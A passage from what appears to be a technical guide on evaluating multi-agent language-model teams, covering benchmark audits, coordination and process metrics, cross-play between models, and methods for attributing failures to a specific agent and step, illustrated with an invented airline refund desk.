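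### Broken tasks and the Relic re-test

Du, Zhang and colleagues reported in *RELIC* (September 2026) that 183 of the 652 pairs were broken because their tests required something that the task description omitted or stated differently. One description asked for support for two file formats, while the tests also required a third. Another named a setting "compress", while the tests called it "compression". In a third case, the tests accepted only one exact error message, which the description did not give.

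The 183 pairs come from 38 underlying problems, because each feature appears in several pairs. The unstated error message alone affected 11 pairs. Du and colleagues classed 111 of the 183 pairs as definitely defective. Most of the others had ambiguous descriptions, and their tests accepted only one of several reasonable readings.

They then rescored published GPT-5.5 runs in three arrangements. The two peers in these runs could also use the version-control tool Git to work together.

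| GPT-5.5 arrangement | All 652 pairs | 469 pairs left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two peers | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Lead agent and team member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

All the scores rose after the audit, so the original benchmark understated what agents can do. But the broken tasks didn't cause the coordination gap, which widened from 5 percentage points to 7. Both figures are well below the 20-point gap for GPT-5, though the model and the tools had changed. The team with a lead agent did better than the single agent on both sets of tasks.

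Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, which turns lessons from failed teamwork into rules that software enforces. In its CooperBench version, two agents still own one feature each and neither is in charge, but they must review each other's changes, test the combined program and confirm that they are submitting the same version. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every condition, a single agent solved 26 of 47 feature pairs, ordinary peers solved 13 and peers under Relic solved 28.

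The difference between 13 and 26 is unlikely to be chance, so this check confirms the original loss with a newer model. The result also suggests that enforced working rules can recover most or all of that loss without changing the model, although the difference between 26 and 28 is far too small to show that Relic beats a single agent. It doesn't show which rule was responsible, and the comparison did not hold budgets equal. Being able to test the combined program may have helped a lot, since the original CooperBench agents worked on separate copies and had to trust each other's reports.

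This narrows the original conclusion. Khatua and colleagues attributed the failures to a lack of social intelligence, and some of them told Stanford HAI that better prompting would not be enough and models would have to be trained to collaborate. They also suggested ways to verify agents' commitments, which is closer to what Relic does. The evidence now supports a claim about agents that work separately and coordinate mainly through messages, but not a general claim that coding agents can't be teammates.

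Another reason for caution about the audit is that Du and colleagues ran it while testing their own system, Relic. A team that looks for faulty tests while its system is failing some of them will tend to find the faults that hurt that system. Of the 183 excluded pairs, Relic had passed 21, while each of the GPT-5.5 arrangements had passed between 51 and 54. On the 616 pairs with a verdict for Relic, Relic scored 63.0% and the GPT-5.5 team with a lead agent scored 63.5%. After the exclusions, Relic led by 79.1% to 74.4%. The 47-pair check is less exposed to this problem because the researchers chose its pairs independently of Relic's results, and the only pair the audit removed was one that Relic had passed and the others had failed.

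### Adjustable difficulty in ALEM

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes ALEM, a survival game that, unlike CooperBench, can vary how much coordination a task needs while keeping the rest of the task the same. Agents explore, mine, craft tools and fight, and some jobs need more than one agent. In a synchronised job, agents have to act on the same target in the same step. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a short time. The game reassigns these requirements in each episode, so agents can't memorise them.

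The number α sets the coordination difficulty, from 0 to 1. As α rises, more jobs need the whole team and handover times get shorter, but the map and the places for joint work stay the same. Specialists always succeed at their own kind of job, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. A non-specialist therefore succeeds 70% of the time at the easy setting (α = 0.3) and 10% of the time at the hard setting (α = 0.9).

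ALEM also scores ordinary progress and coordination separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. At the hard setting, teams of GPT-5.4 agents scored 11.8% for ordinary progress and 4.2% for coordination, while teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents scored 13.8% and 17.5%. The two models differed much more in coordination than in ordinary progress, which a combined score would not show. Agents that had trained in the game for a billion steps reached 17.6% for coordination.

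Three of the researchers played one session at the hard setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 of the 10,000 available steps. The language models averaged 6.2%. One session by people who built the game is a weak estimate of human ability, but it shows that higher scores are possible.

Raising α lowered scores for trained agents and a scripted team, as intended, but changed them little for most language models. Gemini's coordination score rose from 18.0% to 23.4% and then fell to 17.5%. Perhaps most models fail for simpler reasons before the stricter requirements matter. Evaluators should check that a difficulty setting affects the systems under test before using it to draw a difficulty curve.

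### Checking the tasks before trusting the scores

Suppose the airline's evaluator has written 100 split-information requests for the refund desk and gets these invented results:

| Run | Correct final states |
|---|---|
| Joint reference solution | 100 |
| Do nothing | 30 |
| One agent with all the information | 92 |
| Team without messages | 31 |
| Team with messages | 74 |

A **joint reference solution** is a set of correct actions for the whole team, which the evaluator writes out and runs through the grader. Every task should pass, and the official CooperBench package includes such a run with an expected pass rate of 100%. If a task fails, either it is impossible or the grader is wrong. A pass shows only that someone who knows the expected answer can produce it. CooperBench had joint reference solutions from the start, but they did not reveal the unstated requirements.

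In a **do-nothing run**, the evaluator submits the starting state unchanged. Here it passes 30 tasks, because 30 passengers are owed nothing and their ledger is already correct. Up to 30 of the team's 74 points therefore require no work. The evaluator can report the other 70 requests separately or also require a correct explanation to the passenger. For multiple-choice tasks, random guessing provides the same kind of baseline, as the Hidden Profile results show.

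In the **solo run**, one agent gets all the information and tools, with a budget equal to the team's. It solved 92% of the tasks, which shows that they are within the model's ability. The team solved 74%, so the coordination gap is 18 percentage points. If the solo agent had solved only 40%, most of the team's failures might have had little to do with cooperation.

In the run without messages, the booking code still moves from agent to agent, but the evaluator blocks all other communication. The team then does barely better than a desk that never pays, so these tasks require the agents to exchange facts. If the score had stayed near 74, either the agents could guess the missing facts or one of them could see too much. A score that is low both with and without messages is harder to interpret, since the agents may be communicating badly or the task may be faulty. The evaluator can distinguish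 these cases by testing a scripted team that passes on every fact. Giving the agents messages from unrelated tasks is a useful extra control, because it shows whether the content matters or just the additional text.

People audit for broken items by comparing each task description with what the grader accepts. Du and colleagues use the sensible rule that a test may hide particular cases but not requirements. If the description says that the desk must handle every fare, the test can include an unusual one. If the grader rejects a correct refund because the message lacks the word "apologise", the description must ask for that word.

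The auditors should not work on any of the systems under test, and ideally they should finish the audit before seeing the results. If they start from failures, they should check a sample of passes just as carefully. Any task they exclude has to be excluded for every system, and the evaluator should report scores with and without the excluded tasks.

One faulty fare rule can invalidate every request that uses it, so auditors should trace each fault to all the tasks it affects. The margin of error also has to account for material shared between tasks, since CooperBench's 652 tasks use only 199 features.

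## Measuring how well the agents work together

The refund desk's coordination gap of 18 points shows that the team performs worse when it splits the work, but doesn't show why. The intake agent may leave facts out of its notes, the fare-rules agent may never ask for them, or the payment agent may pay before the ruling arrives. Each fault needs a different fix, but the success rate can't distinguish between them because they all lower it in the same way.

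Successful runs can also contain faults. *CoCoBench* gives teams of agents household tasks in a simulator and records both whether they reach the goal and whether their plans are legal, meaning that they follow rules such as not closing a cabinet before everything is inside. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal in 63.1% of runs but had a legal plan in only 47.2%, so at least 15.9% of its runs succeeded despite breaking a rule. Claude Opus 4.8 had a legal plan in 96.3% of runs but reached the goal in 78.5%, so at least 17.8% of its runs followed the rules and still failed.

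To tell such cases apart, evaluators add process measures, which score how the agents worked as well as where they ended up.

### Milestones and who reached them

An evaluator can divide a task into milestones and record which agents helped to reach each one. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, did this for six kinds of task, including research proposals, building in Minecraft and Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to eliminate the villagers. While the agents work, a language model notes which milestones they have reached and who contributed. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of M milestones, its score is nⱼ/M. The team's score is the average over all N agents:

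team score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)/(N × M)

Say the refund desk has four milestones: the facts are complete, the ruling is right, the amount is right, and the money has gone out. If the intake agent contributes to two of them, the fare-rules agent to two and the payment agent to one, the team scores (2 + 2 + 1)/(3 × 4), or 0.42.

This average is hard to interpret because a team can work well and still score low. If exactly one agent contributes to each milestone, which may be the most efficient way to work, the team scores 1/N, or 0.33 for three agents. It would score 1 only if every agent contributed to every milestone. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as teams grew from one agent to seven, and attributed this to the difficulty of collaborating in larger groups. The formula could produce the same fall even if the extra agents did no harm. The counts for individual agents are more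 useful, because an agent that contributes to no milestones over many runs may be unnecessary.

MultiAgentBench also has a coordination score, for which a model judge rates the agents' communication and planning. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of five models, 75.0 out of 100, but its agents built almost nothing and had the lowest task score, 0.21. GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 on the task.

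The model judge may also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 60 Werewolf tasks and reported that average communication ratings differed by at most 0.38 points on a five-point scale, but their own averages for GPT-4o mini differ by 0.61. The annotators rated GPT-4o mini above Llama 3.1 70B, while the judge rated it slightly below.

### Asking for help and giving it

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores asking for help separately from responding to a request. Two agents cook in a divided kitchen. One has the ingredients, dishes and chopping board; the other has the pot and oven. They pass things over a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe.

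For each task, the evaluator writes down the correct sequence of actions for each agent, or several sequences if there is more than one good way. The agent's progress score is

(1 + β²)D/(m + β²n)

Here m is the number of actions in the correct sequence, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number of correct steps it completed in order, starting from the first. The constant β, set to 0.95, controls how much the score drops for unnecessary actions. If several sequences are correct, the score uses the best match.

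In one example, the agent should fetch tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. It does the first three steps, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. D is 3, both m and n are 5, and the score is 0.6. ROUGE-L, a common measure of text overlap, would give 0.8, because it also matches the final "put on the counter" even though the agent put down the egg instead of the tofu.

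A request is correct if the actions it asks for would raise the partner's progress score, and a response is correct if it does raise that score. The initiating score is the number of correct requests divided by the number of collaborations the task requires. The responding score is calculated the same way from correct responses.

Most of the larger models among the 11 tested were better at responding than at initiating. The researchers attribute this to models being good at following instructions, which include requests from a partner. Both scores fell as tasks required more joint steps, and the same joint action failed more often late in a task than early. GPT-4o completed 94% of the simplest tasks and 4% of the hardest, while pairs of people did well at every level. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between responding and initiating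 is still useful.

Suppose that in 50 test requests on the refund desk, the fare-rules agent needs to ask the intake agent how far the flight moved. It asks in 30 of them and gets the right answer 29 times, so the desk's problem is that the fare-rules agent often doesn't ask. The published formulas divide both counts by 50, which would give 60% for asking and 58% for answering. The intake agent would then look bad because of questions it never received. Dividing the 29 right answers by the 30 questions is fairer and gives 97%.

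This kind of scoring needs a complete list of good action sequences, which is feasible for a kitchen with fixed recipes or a refund procedure. In open-ended work, a team that found a good sequence the evaluator hadn't listed would get a low score.

### Four separate skills

CoCoBench counts particular events in the trace. Each of its 897 tasks depends mainly on one of four skills, and each skill has its own score between 0 and 1.

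| Skill | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task allocation | Putting away several groceries in parallel | min(1, T\*/T) |
| Ordering | Closing a cabinet only when everything is inside | p(1 − v/n) |
| Mutual exclusion | Taking turns with the only knife | (1 − c/a) × min(1, T\*/L) |
| Handoff | Passing objects on by way of a table | 1 − min(1, (o + w)/h) |

For allocation, T is the time the team took and T\* is the time a reference plan takes. For ordering, v is the number of violations among the n actions whose order matters, and p drops from 1 to 0.5 if any agent took an action it wasn't allowed to take or acted before a precondition was met. For mutual exclusion, a is the number of attempts to use the shared tool, c is the number of collisions in those attempts, and L is the number of steps the team executed. For handoffs, h is the number that succeeded, o is the number of times an agent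 overfilled the table, and w is the number of times its partner waited at an empty one.

The handoff score would be quite easy to apply to the refund desk. If the intake agent hands off 20 cases in an hour, and in that hour cases pile up twice and the next agent sits idle three times, the score is 1 − (2 + 3)/20, or 0.75.

The following table shows success rates for four of the 11 models, with the skill score in brackets.

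| Skill | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K2.6 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 57.3% (0.63) | 38.1% (0.50) | 71.6% (0.64) | 95.0% (0.91) |
| Ordering | 90.2% (0.96) | 94.7% (1.00) | 3.6% (0.44) | 4.9% (0.45) |
| Mutual exclusion | 96.5% (1.00) | 93.9% (0.99) | 93.5% (0.99) | 1.3% (0.73) |
| Handoff | 94.2% (0.99) | 85.7% (0.99) | 61.6% (0.77) | 0.0% (0.18) |

GPT-5.6-sol had the highest overall success rate, 84.8%, but it did far worse at allocation than Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that failed at nearly everything else. Kimi-K2.6 was almost perfect at sharing the knife but hardly ever got an ordering task right. In these runs, one model saw what all the agents saw and chose every agent's actions, so the table shows how well a model plans for a team, not how well it communicates with teammates.

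The skill score and the success rate only make sense together, because a team can have a high skill score and almost never succeed, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with 0.73 for mutual exclusion. The skill score covers only what the agents did before the run ended. A team that takes the knife once without a collision and then gives up has a small L, so it scores 1.

A low allocation score may mean that the orchestrator chose a poor plan or didn't realise that a better one existed. *TandemBench* (Li, Feng and Qin, 2026) tested these two abilities separately by having one model choose plans for a two-member kitchen team. Qwen3.8-27B did best, picking the fastest of four plans 82.8% of the time. In a second test, the fastest plan was missing from half of the questions, and the model had to say whether a faster plan existed than those listed. It was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.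 One small model said that a faster plan existed in about 98% of cases, whether or not one did, so it would have scored about 98% if the fastest plan had been missing from every question.

### Testing the measures

If a measure reflects cooperation, its scores should get worse when the evaluator makes cooperation harder. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CollabSim* with four experiments taken from research on human teams. They restricted messages, changed what agents could see of each other's work and varied the size of the group.

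In DayTrader, one of the experiments, each agent divides its money between a private investment and a shared pool that earns more for the group. The cooperation rate is the share of investments that go to the pool. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary agents and agents whose prompts included theories of collaboration, first with normal messaging and then with limits on it.

| Model | Ordinary agents, normal → limited | Agents with theory prompts, normal → limited |
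|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 61.2% → 0% | 82.9% → 5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% → 0% | 56.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% → 0% | 3.7% → 1.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% → 0% | 83.1% → 6.7% |

Chen and colleagues write that the rate dropped for all four models, but their figures for Qwen3.6 show no drop in either version. The rate fell in five of the eight comparisons, and the changes for GPT-5.5 are tiny. Two sets of agents were already at zero, so their rate could not fall. The samples also seem to be small, because accuracy in another of the experiments took only the values 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%, as a single vote by three agents would produce. There is some evidence that the measure responds to poorer communication, but it is weaker than it first appears.

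An evaluator can run the same check on the refund desk by blocking a quarter of the messages at random. The share of needed facts that arrive should fall. If it doesn't, the grader is probably counting something else. The check works only if the share starts well above zero and there are enough runs to tell a fall from chance.

Scores for separate skills should also measure different things. CoCoBench applied all four of its scoring rules to the same 897 runs by GPT-5.6-sol and calculated the correlation between each pair of scores. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. All the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.16, so a run's score on one skill barely predicts its score on another.

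However, GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.96 or more on three of the four skills, and scores that barely vary rarely correlate strongly with anything. Across the 11 models, though, those that score well on ordering also tend to score well on handoffs, with a correlation of about 0.75 between the published averages. Allocation doesn't follow this pattern. The ordering and handoff scores therefore overlap a good deal for ranking models, but an evaluator still needs both to work out what went wrong in a particular run.

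### One member's contribution

Milestone counts show that an agent took part, but not whether the team needed it. To find out, the evaluator has to run the team without that agent. Deleting an agent from the refund desk would break the process, so the evaluator replaces it with a basic script. The intake script forwards only the booking code and ticket price. The fare-rules script always returns a ruling that the airline owes nothing, and the payment script pays the amount in the ruling without checking for earlier refunds.

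These are invented results for the 100 test requests:

| Real agents (scripts do the rest) | Correct final states |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Intake only | 30 |
| Fare-rules only | 42 |
| Payment only | 30 |
| Intake and fare-rules | 60 |
| Intake and payment | 30 |
| Fare-rules and payment | 50 |
| All three | 74 |

Removing the intake agent from the full team lowers its score by 24 points, removing the fare-rules agent by 44, and removing the payment agent by 14. These drops add up to 82 points, although the full team scores only 44 points higher than the scripts. The agents depend on each other, so removing them one at a time counts some gains more than once.

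The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 44 points among the agents without double counting. The evaluator imagines the agents joining one at a time, notes how much the score rises as each one joins, and averages each agent's contribution over all possible orders (six for three agents).

| Order of joining | Intake adds | Fare-rules adds | Payment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, fare-rules, payment | 0 | 30 | 14 |
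| Intake, payment, fare-rules | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Fare-rules, intake, payment | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Fare-rules, payment, intake | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Payment, intake, fare-rules | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Payment, fare-rules, intake | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **11** | **27** | **6** |

The fare-rules agent gets more than half of the credit, but it would get less if the script that replaces it were better. Chance also affects the results, since each success rate from 100 requests has a standard error of roughly 5 points. The evaluator should use more requests and repeat the runs before drawing firm conclusions from the payment agent's 6 points. An agent with a low value may still be needed for another reason, such as keeping the power to pay separate.

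The number of combinations doubles with every extra agent, from 8 for three agents to 1,024 for ten, so for larger teams evaluators would have to sample some of the orders. Evaluators can also estimate what a single message contributed by running the team with and without it. This seems to be rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collected 84 works on training agent teams and related topics, and only one explicitly estimates the effect of individual messages this way.

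### Unfamiliar partners

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners built on other models or by other developers. So far the refund desk's agents have only worked with each other, but a travel agency's agent or a passenger's own assistant might also write to the desk, and the airline can't choose which model it runs on.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each get a six-by-six map with about half the squares missing, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents have up to 50 turns and must agree on every move, but they can communicate however they like. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the route. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance still to go after the last valid move. A pair that covers six steps of an eight-step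 path scores 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or the two partial ones. Comparing these results separates trouble combining the maps from trouble communicating. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The drop seemed especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger one.

The cross-play results below are for four models from different developers. Each row is the model that sends the first message, and each column is its partner.

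| First message from | Grok 3 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each model paired with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scores lowest there, at 0.48, but it averages 0.80 when paired with Grok 3 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 averages 0.70 with the same two partners. An evaluator who tested models only with their own copies would therefore wrongly choose GPT-4.1 over Claude Sonnet 4 for a mixed team. The margins of error are between 0.04 and 0.09, so small differences between cells mean little.

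A pair's score depends on which agent starts. Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 together score 0.90 when Grok sends the first message and 0.76 when Claude does. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini score 0.77 when o3 starts and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini does. In the examples Davidson and colleagues show, o3 opens by listing its map square by square, explaining how it numbers the rows and columns, and asking about the squares it can't see. GPT-4.1 mini opens by suggesting a move to the right. When o3 replies to a message like that, it partly copies the style and plans only a step or two ahead.

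A poor start to a collaboration can do lasting damage. In one pair of Grok 3 agents, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The coordinates of the start and the goal were the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first.

To test how much the opening contributes, Davidson and colleagues let o3 send one message and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. This raised the weak pair's score substantially, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weak pair had already been talking. The models are from 2025 and a maze is a simple task, so newer agents may not need this help. The method still applies, and every pair should be tested with each agent starting. On the refund desk, the outside agent will usually write first, so the results with the partner starting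 matter more.

### Agents with different interests

The partners in the maze have the same goal, but a passenger's assistant and the airline may not, since the assistant is trying to get a large refund and the airline is trying to give the correct one. Each side needs its own score, because an average of the two would not show whether one gained at the other's expense.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf. Each game has two werewolves and six villagers, two of whom have special powers. Raw win rates are misleading because some roles are easier than others. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of games under the usual rules and 56.7% after changes to make the game fairer. The main ranking therefore compares models within each role.

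Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tested which models work well together. They formed all 28 possible pairs of models and counted one pair as beating another when both of its members won a game and both members of the other pair lost. The result was inconclusive because many pairs were only a few rating points apart, and the top three were tied under one ranking method. The researchers suggest that missing data may be partly responsible, since 368 of the 756 possible comparisons (they give 48%) were empty.

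More games would fill few of the 368 empty comparisons, because the counting rule doesn't allow comparisons between pairs that share a model. Each pair shares a model with 12 of the other 27, which accounts for 336 of the empty comparisons. A more basic problem is that two strong players who ignored each other would still rank highly as a pair. To measure how well two models work together, an evaluator would have to compare their results as a pair with how each does with other partners.

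A second analysis replaces one member of a team and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect of replacing model a with model b is

average over all teams containing a of [win rate with b − win rate with a]

A positive number means that the replacement helps. (The formula in *Game Arena* has the two win rates reversed, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.) Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced, while GPT-5 mini and two Grok models were generally weak teammates. The effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on which model it replaced. This measure is more informative than the ranking of pairs, but because it averages over all partners, it again shows which models are strong teammates in general, not which models work well together.

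### Messages and agreement

Message counts are easy to collect but don't reliably show how well a team cooperates. The CooperBench pairs scored about the same with and without messages. In CollabSim's Map Task, one agent describes a route and the other draws it. Llama 4 agents exchanged 133 messages and reached a route accuracy of 0.05, while GPT-5.5 agents exchanged 12 and reached 0.52. When the agent giving directions could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 agents exchanged 33 messages and reached 0.98.

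Messages between agents also don't reliably make up for what each agent can't see. In a CoCoBench comparison with four models, a single model that saw everything and directed all the agents succeeded in 48.0% of runs. Separate agents succeeded in 36.7% of runs without messages and 39.6% with them, so messages closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Agreement is not a reliable sign of cooperation, because agents can agree on something that is bad for the group. In one DayTrader run, the agents assured each other that they would all invest privately and then did, so the shared pool got nothing. With nine agents instead of three, the agents with theory prompts cooperated less in all four models, but their stated confidence that they shared an understanding stayed about the same or rose. In the Werewolf games, players usually settled on a common target before they voted, so every model scored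 close to the maximum for successful voting, and the score didn't help distinguish good players from bad ones.

Some disagreement is useful. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement were about 40% lower for pairs of identical models than for mixed pairs, but that doesn't mean the identical pairs were right more often. Grok 3 mini, the best partner in the table above, challenged wrong moves. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and proposed turning back. Grok pointed out that this contradicted Gemini's earlier report, and Gemini corrected itself.

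For the refund desk, counting facts is better than counting messages. The evaluator knows which facts have to pass from one agent to another in each test request, and can check whether they arrived and whether the receiving agent used them. Suppose the airline has already refunded part of the ticket in 40 test requests. The payment agent reports this to the fare-rules agent in 30 of them and leaves it out in the other 10. Of those 30, the fare-rules agent corrects the amount in 24 and fails to use the information in 6.

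## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

The evaluator could count the missing and unused refund reports above because the evaluator knew in advance which fact had to arrive. In most failed runs, nobody knows beforehand what will go wrong, so someone has to work it out from the trace. Attribution traces one failure to an agent and a step to show where to make a change, whereas sorting many failures into types shows what a system tends to get wrong.

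### Types of failure

The three causes of failure in CooperBench come from pairs of coding agents. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, covers a wider range of systems. The researchers read 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. They then used a model judge to help extend the collection to more than 1,600 annotated traces.

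| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step it has already finished | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for missing information | 32% |
| Verification | An agent checks the result badly or stops too early | 24% |

These shares depend on the systems studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of its modes (repeating a step, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. They make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST's data, and without them misalignment between agents would be the largest group. The airline should count its own failures instead of assuming that 44% of them come from system design.

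Shares also mean little unless different people would label the same trace in the same way. MAST's annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is the agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check 100 refund traces for a certain fault. Each marks 20 as faulty, and they agree on 90. If each had marked 20% of traces as faulty at random, both would say "faulty" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and "fine" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Although the raters agree on 90% of traces overall, they agree on only 15 of the 20 that each considers faulty. To reach a kappa of 0.88 with the same number of faults, they would have to agree on about 96 traces.

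### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave attribution a formal target. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, correct what agent i did at step t, keep everything before that step, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. Call the new run τ(i, t). The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

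Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

If several pairs qualify, the earliest one counts. In the following invented trace, the airline owes €210 for the unused flight home.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step fix the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Opens the booking, which shows that the passenger took the outbound flight | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Intake | Misreads it and writes "neither flight used" | Yes |
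| 3 | Fare-rules | Looks up the three-hour rule | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Fare-rules | Rules that the airline owes €420 | Yes |
| 5 | Payment | Pays €420 | Yes |

The misreading at step 2 causes a wrong payment three steps later. Correcting step 4 or 5 would also have prevented the wrong payment, but step 2 comes first, so the decisive error is (intake, 2).

Under other definitions, a different agent can be at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the payment agent is supposed to compare every ruling with the booking, the run can still recover until step 5. The payment agent is then at fault under this definition because it missed the check, but the intake agent is still at fault under the first definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separately marks the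 origin, the earliest step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. Evaluators need to pick a definition before labeling, and accuracy figures from benchmarks with different definitions aren't directly comparable.

### Searching the trace

For the Who&When benchmark of May 2025, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the same agents and steps in three ways:

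- It reads the whole trace at once and names an agent and a step.
- It reads step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- In a binary search, it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
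| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

The accuracy figures are averages over two kinds of system, and over tests where the judge did and didn't have the correct answer to the task. The token counts cover only the 58 runs of a hand-built system, which were mostly longer than the others. The best results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from two different methods. Reading the whole trace at once helps the judge identify the agent, because it shows how the agents affected each other. A step-by-step judge can concentrate on one action at a time, but on the refund trace it would have to decide whether step 2 was the mistake before seeing the overpayment.

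Combining the two methods, by first finding the agent and then checking only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on the hand-built system from 7.9% to 12.3% but used 149,177 tokens. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for every method. The verdicts were more useful when totalled by agent than individually, because all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. An evaluator could use these totals to decide which agent to work on first.

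### Fuller records and error propagation

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. TraceElephant, an April 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 220 failed runs with the agents' full inputs, the tool logs and a description of each system. A GPT-4o agent that could browse these records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system descriptions, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Missing records therefore probably explain some of the low accuracy on Who&When. For example, if the refund desk's log shows only that the payment agent sent €420, nobody can tell whether that agent received a wrong ruling or misread a correct one.

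The ranking of the simple methods also changed. Reading the whole trace at once found the right step 28.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs overwhelmed the step-by-step judge. Evaluators would benefit from trying both methods on a few of their own labelled traces.

People don't always agree on the step either. In the first round of labelling, Chen and colleagues' three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This measure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works for more than two raters. The annotators settled their differences by discussion, but a model's answer that differs from the final label may sometimes be reasonable.

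Liao, Zhai and colleagues got better results on Who&When by following the error through the trace (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, October 2026). Their method, EMFA, first finds the step where the failure becomes visible. It then works backwards to every step that supplied information to that one, and forwards again to mark where an error entered, passed through or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

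On the refund trace, EMFA would work back from the €420 payment through the ruling to the note. It would find that the note contradicts the booking and that the ruling only passes on this error.

EMFA named the right step in 50.0% of the 126 runs from automatically generated systems and 32.8% of the 58 runs from the hand-built one. The best earlier method scored 45.6% and 29.3%. The gain on the hand-built system is only two runs, so it could easily be chance. EMFA named the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1% of runs, respectively. It did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed the prompts for GPT-4o.

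A high score can also come from how the labels are distributed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the trace, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The same rule did little better than chance where a replay could confirm the decisive step. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule, and several published methods still beat it. Larger benchmarks don't remove the problem. Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs with synthetic errors, according to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in those runs that help predict the labels.

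### Replaying with one step corrected

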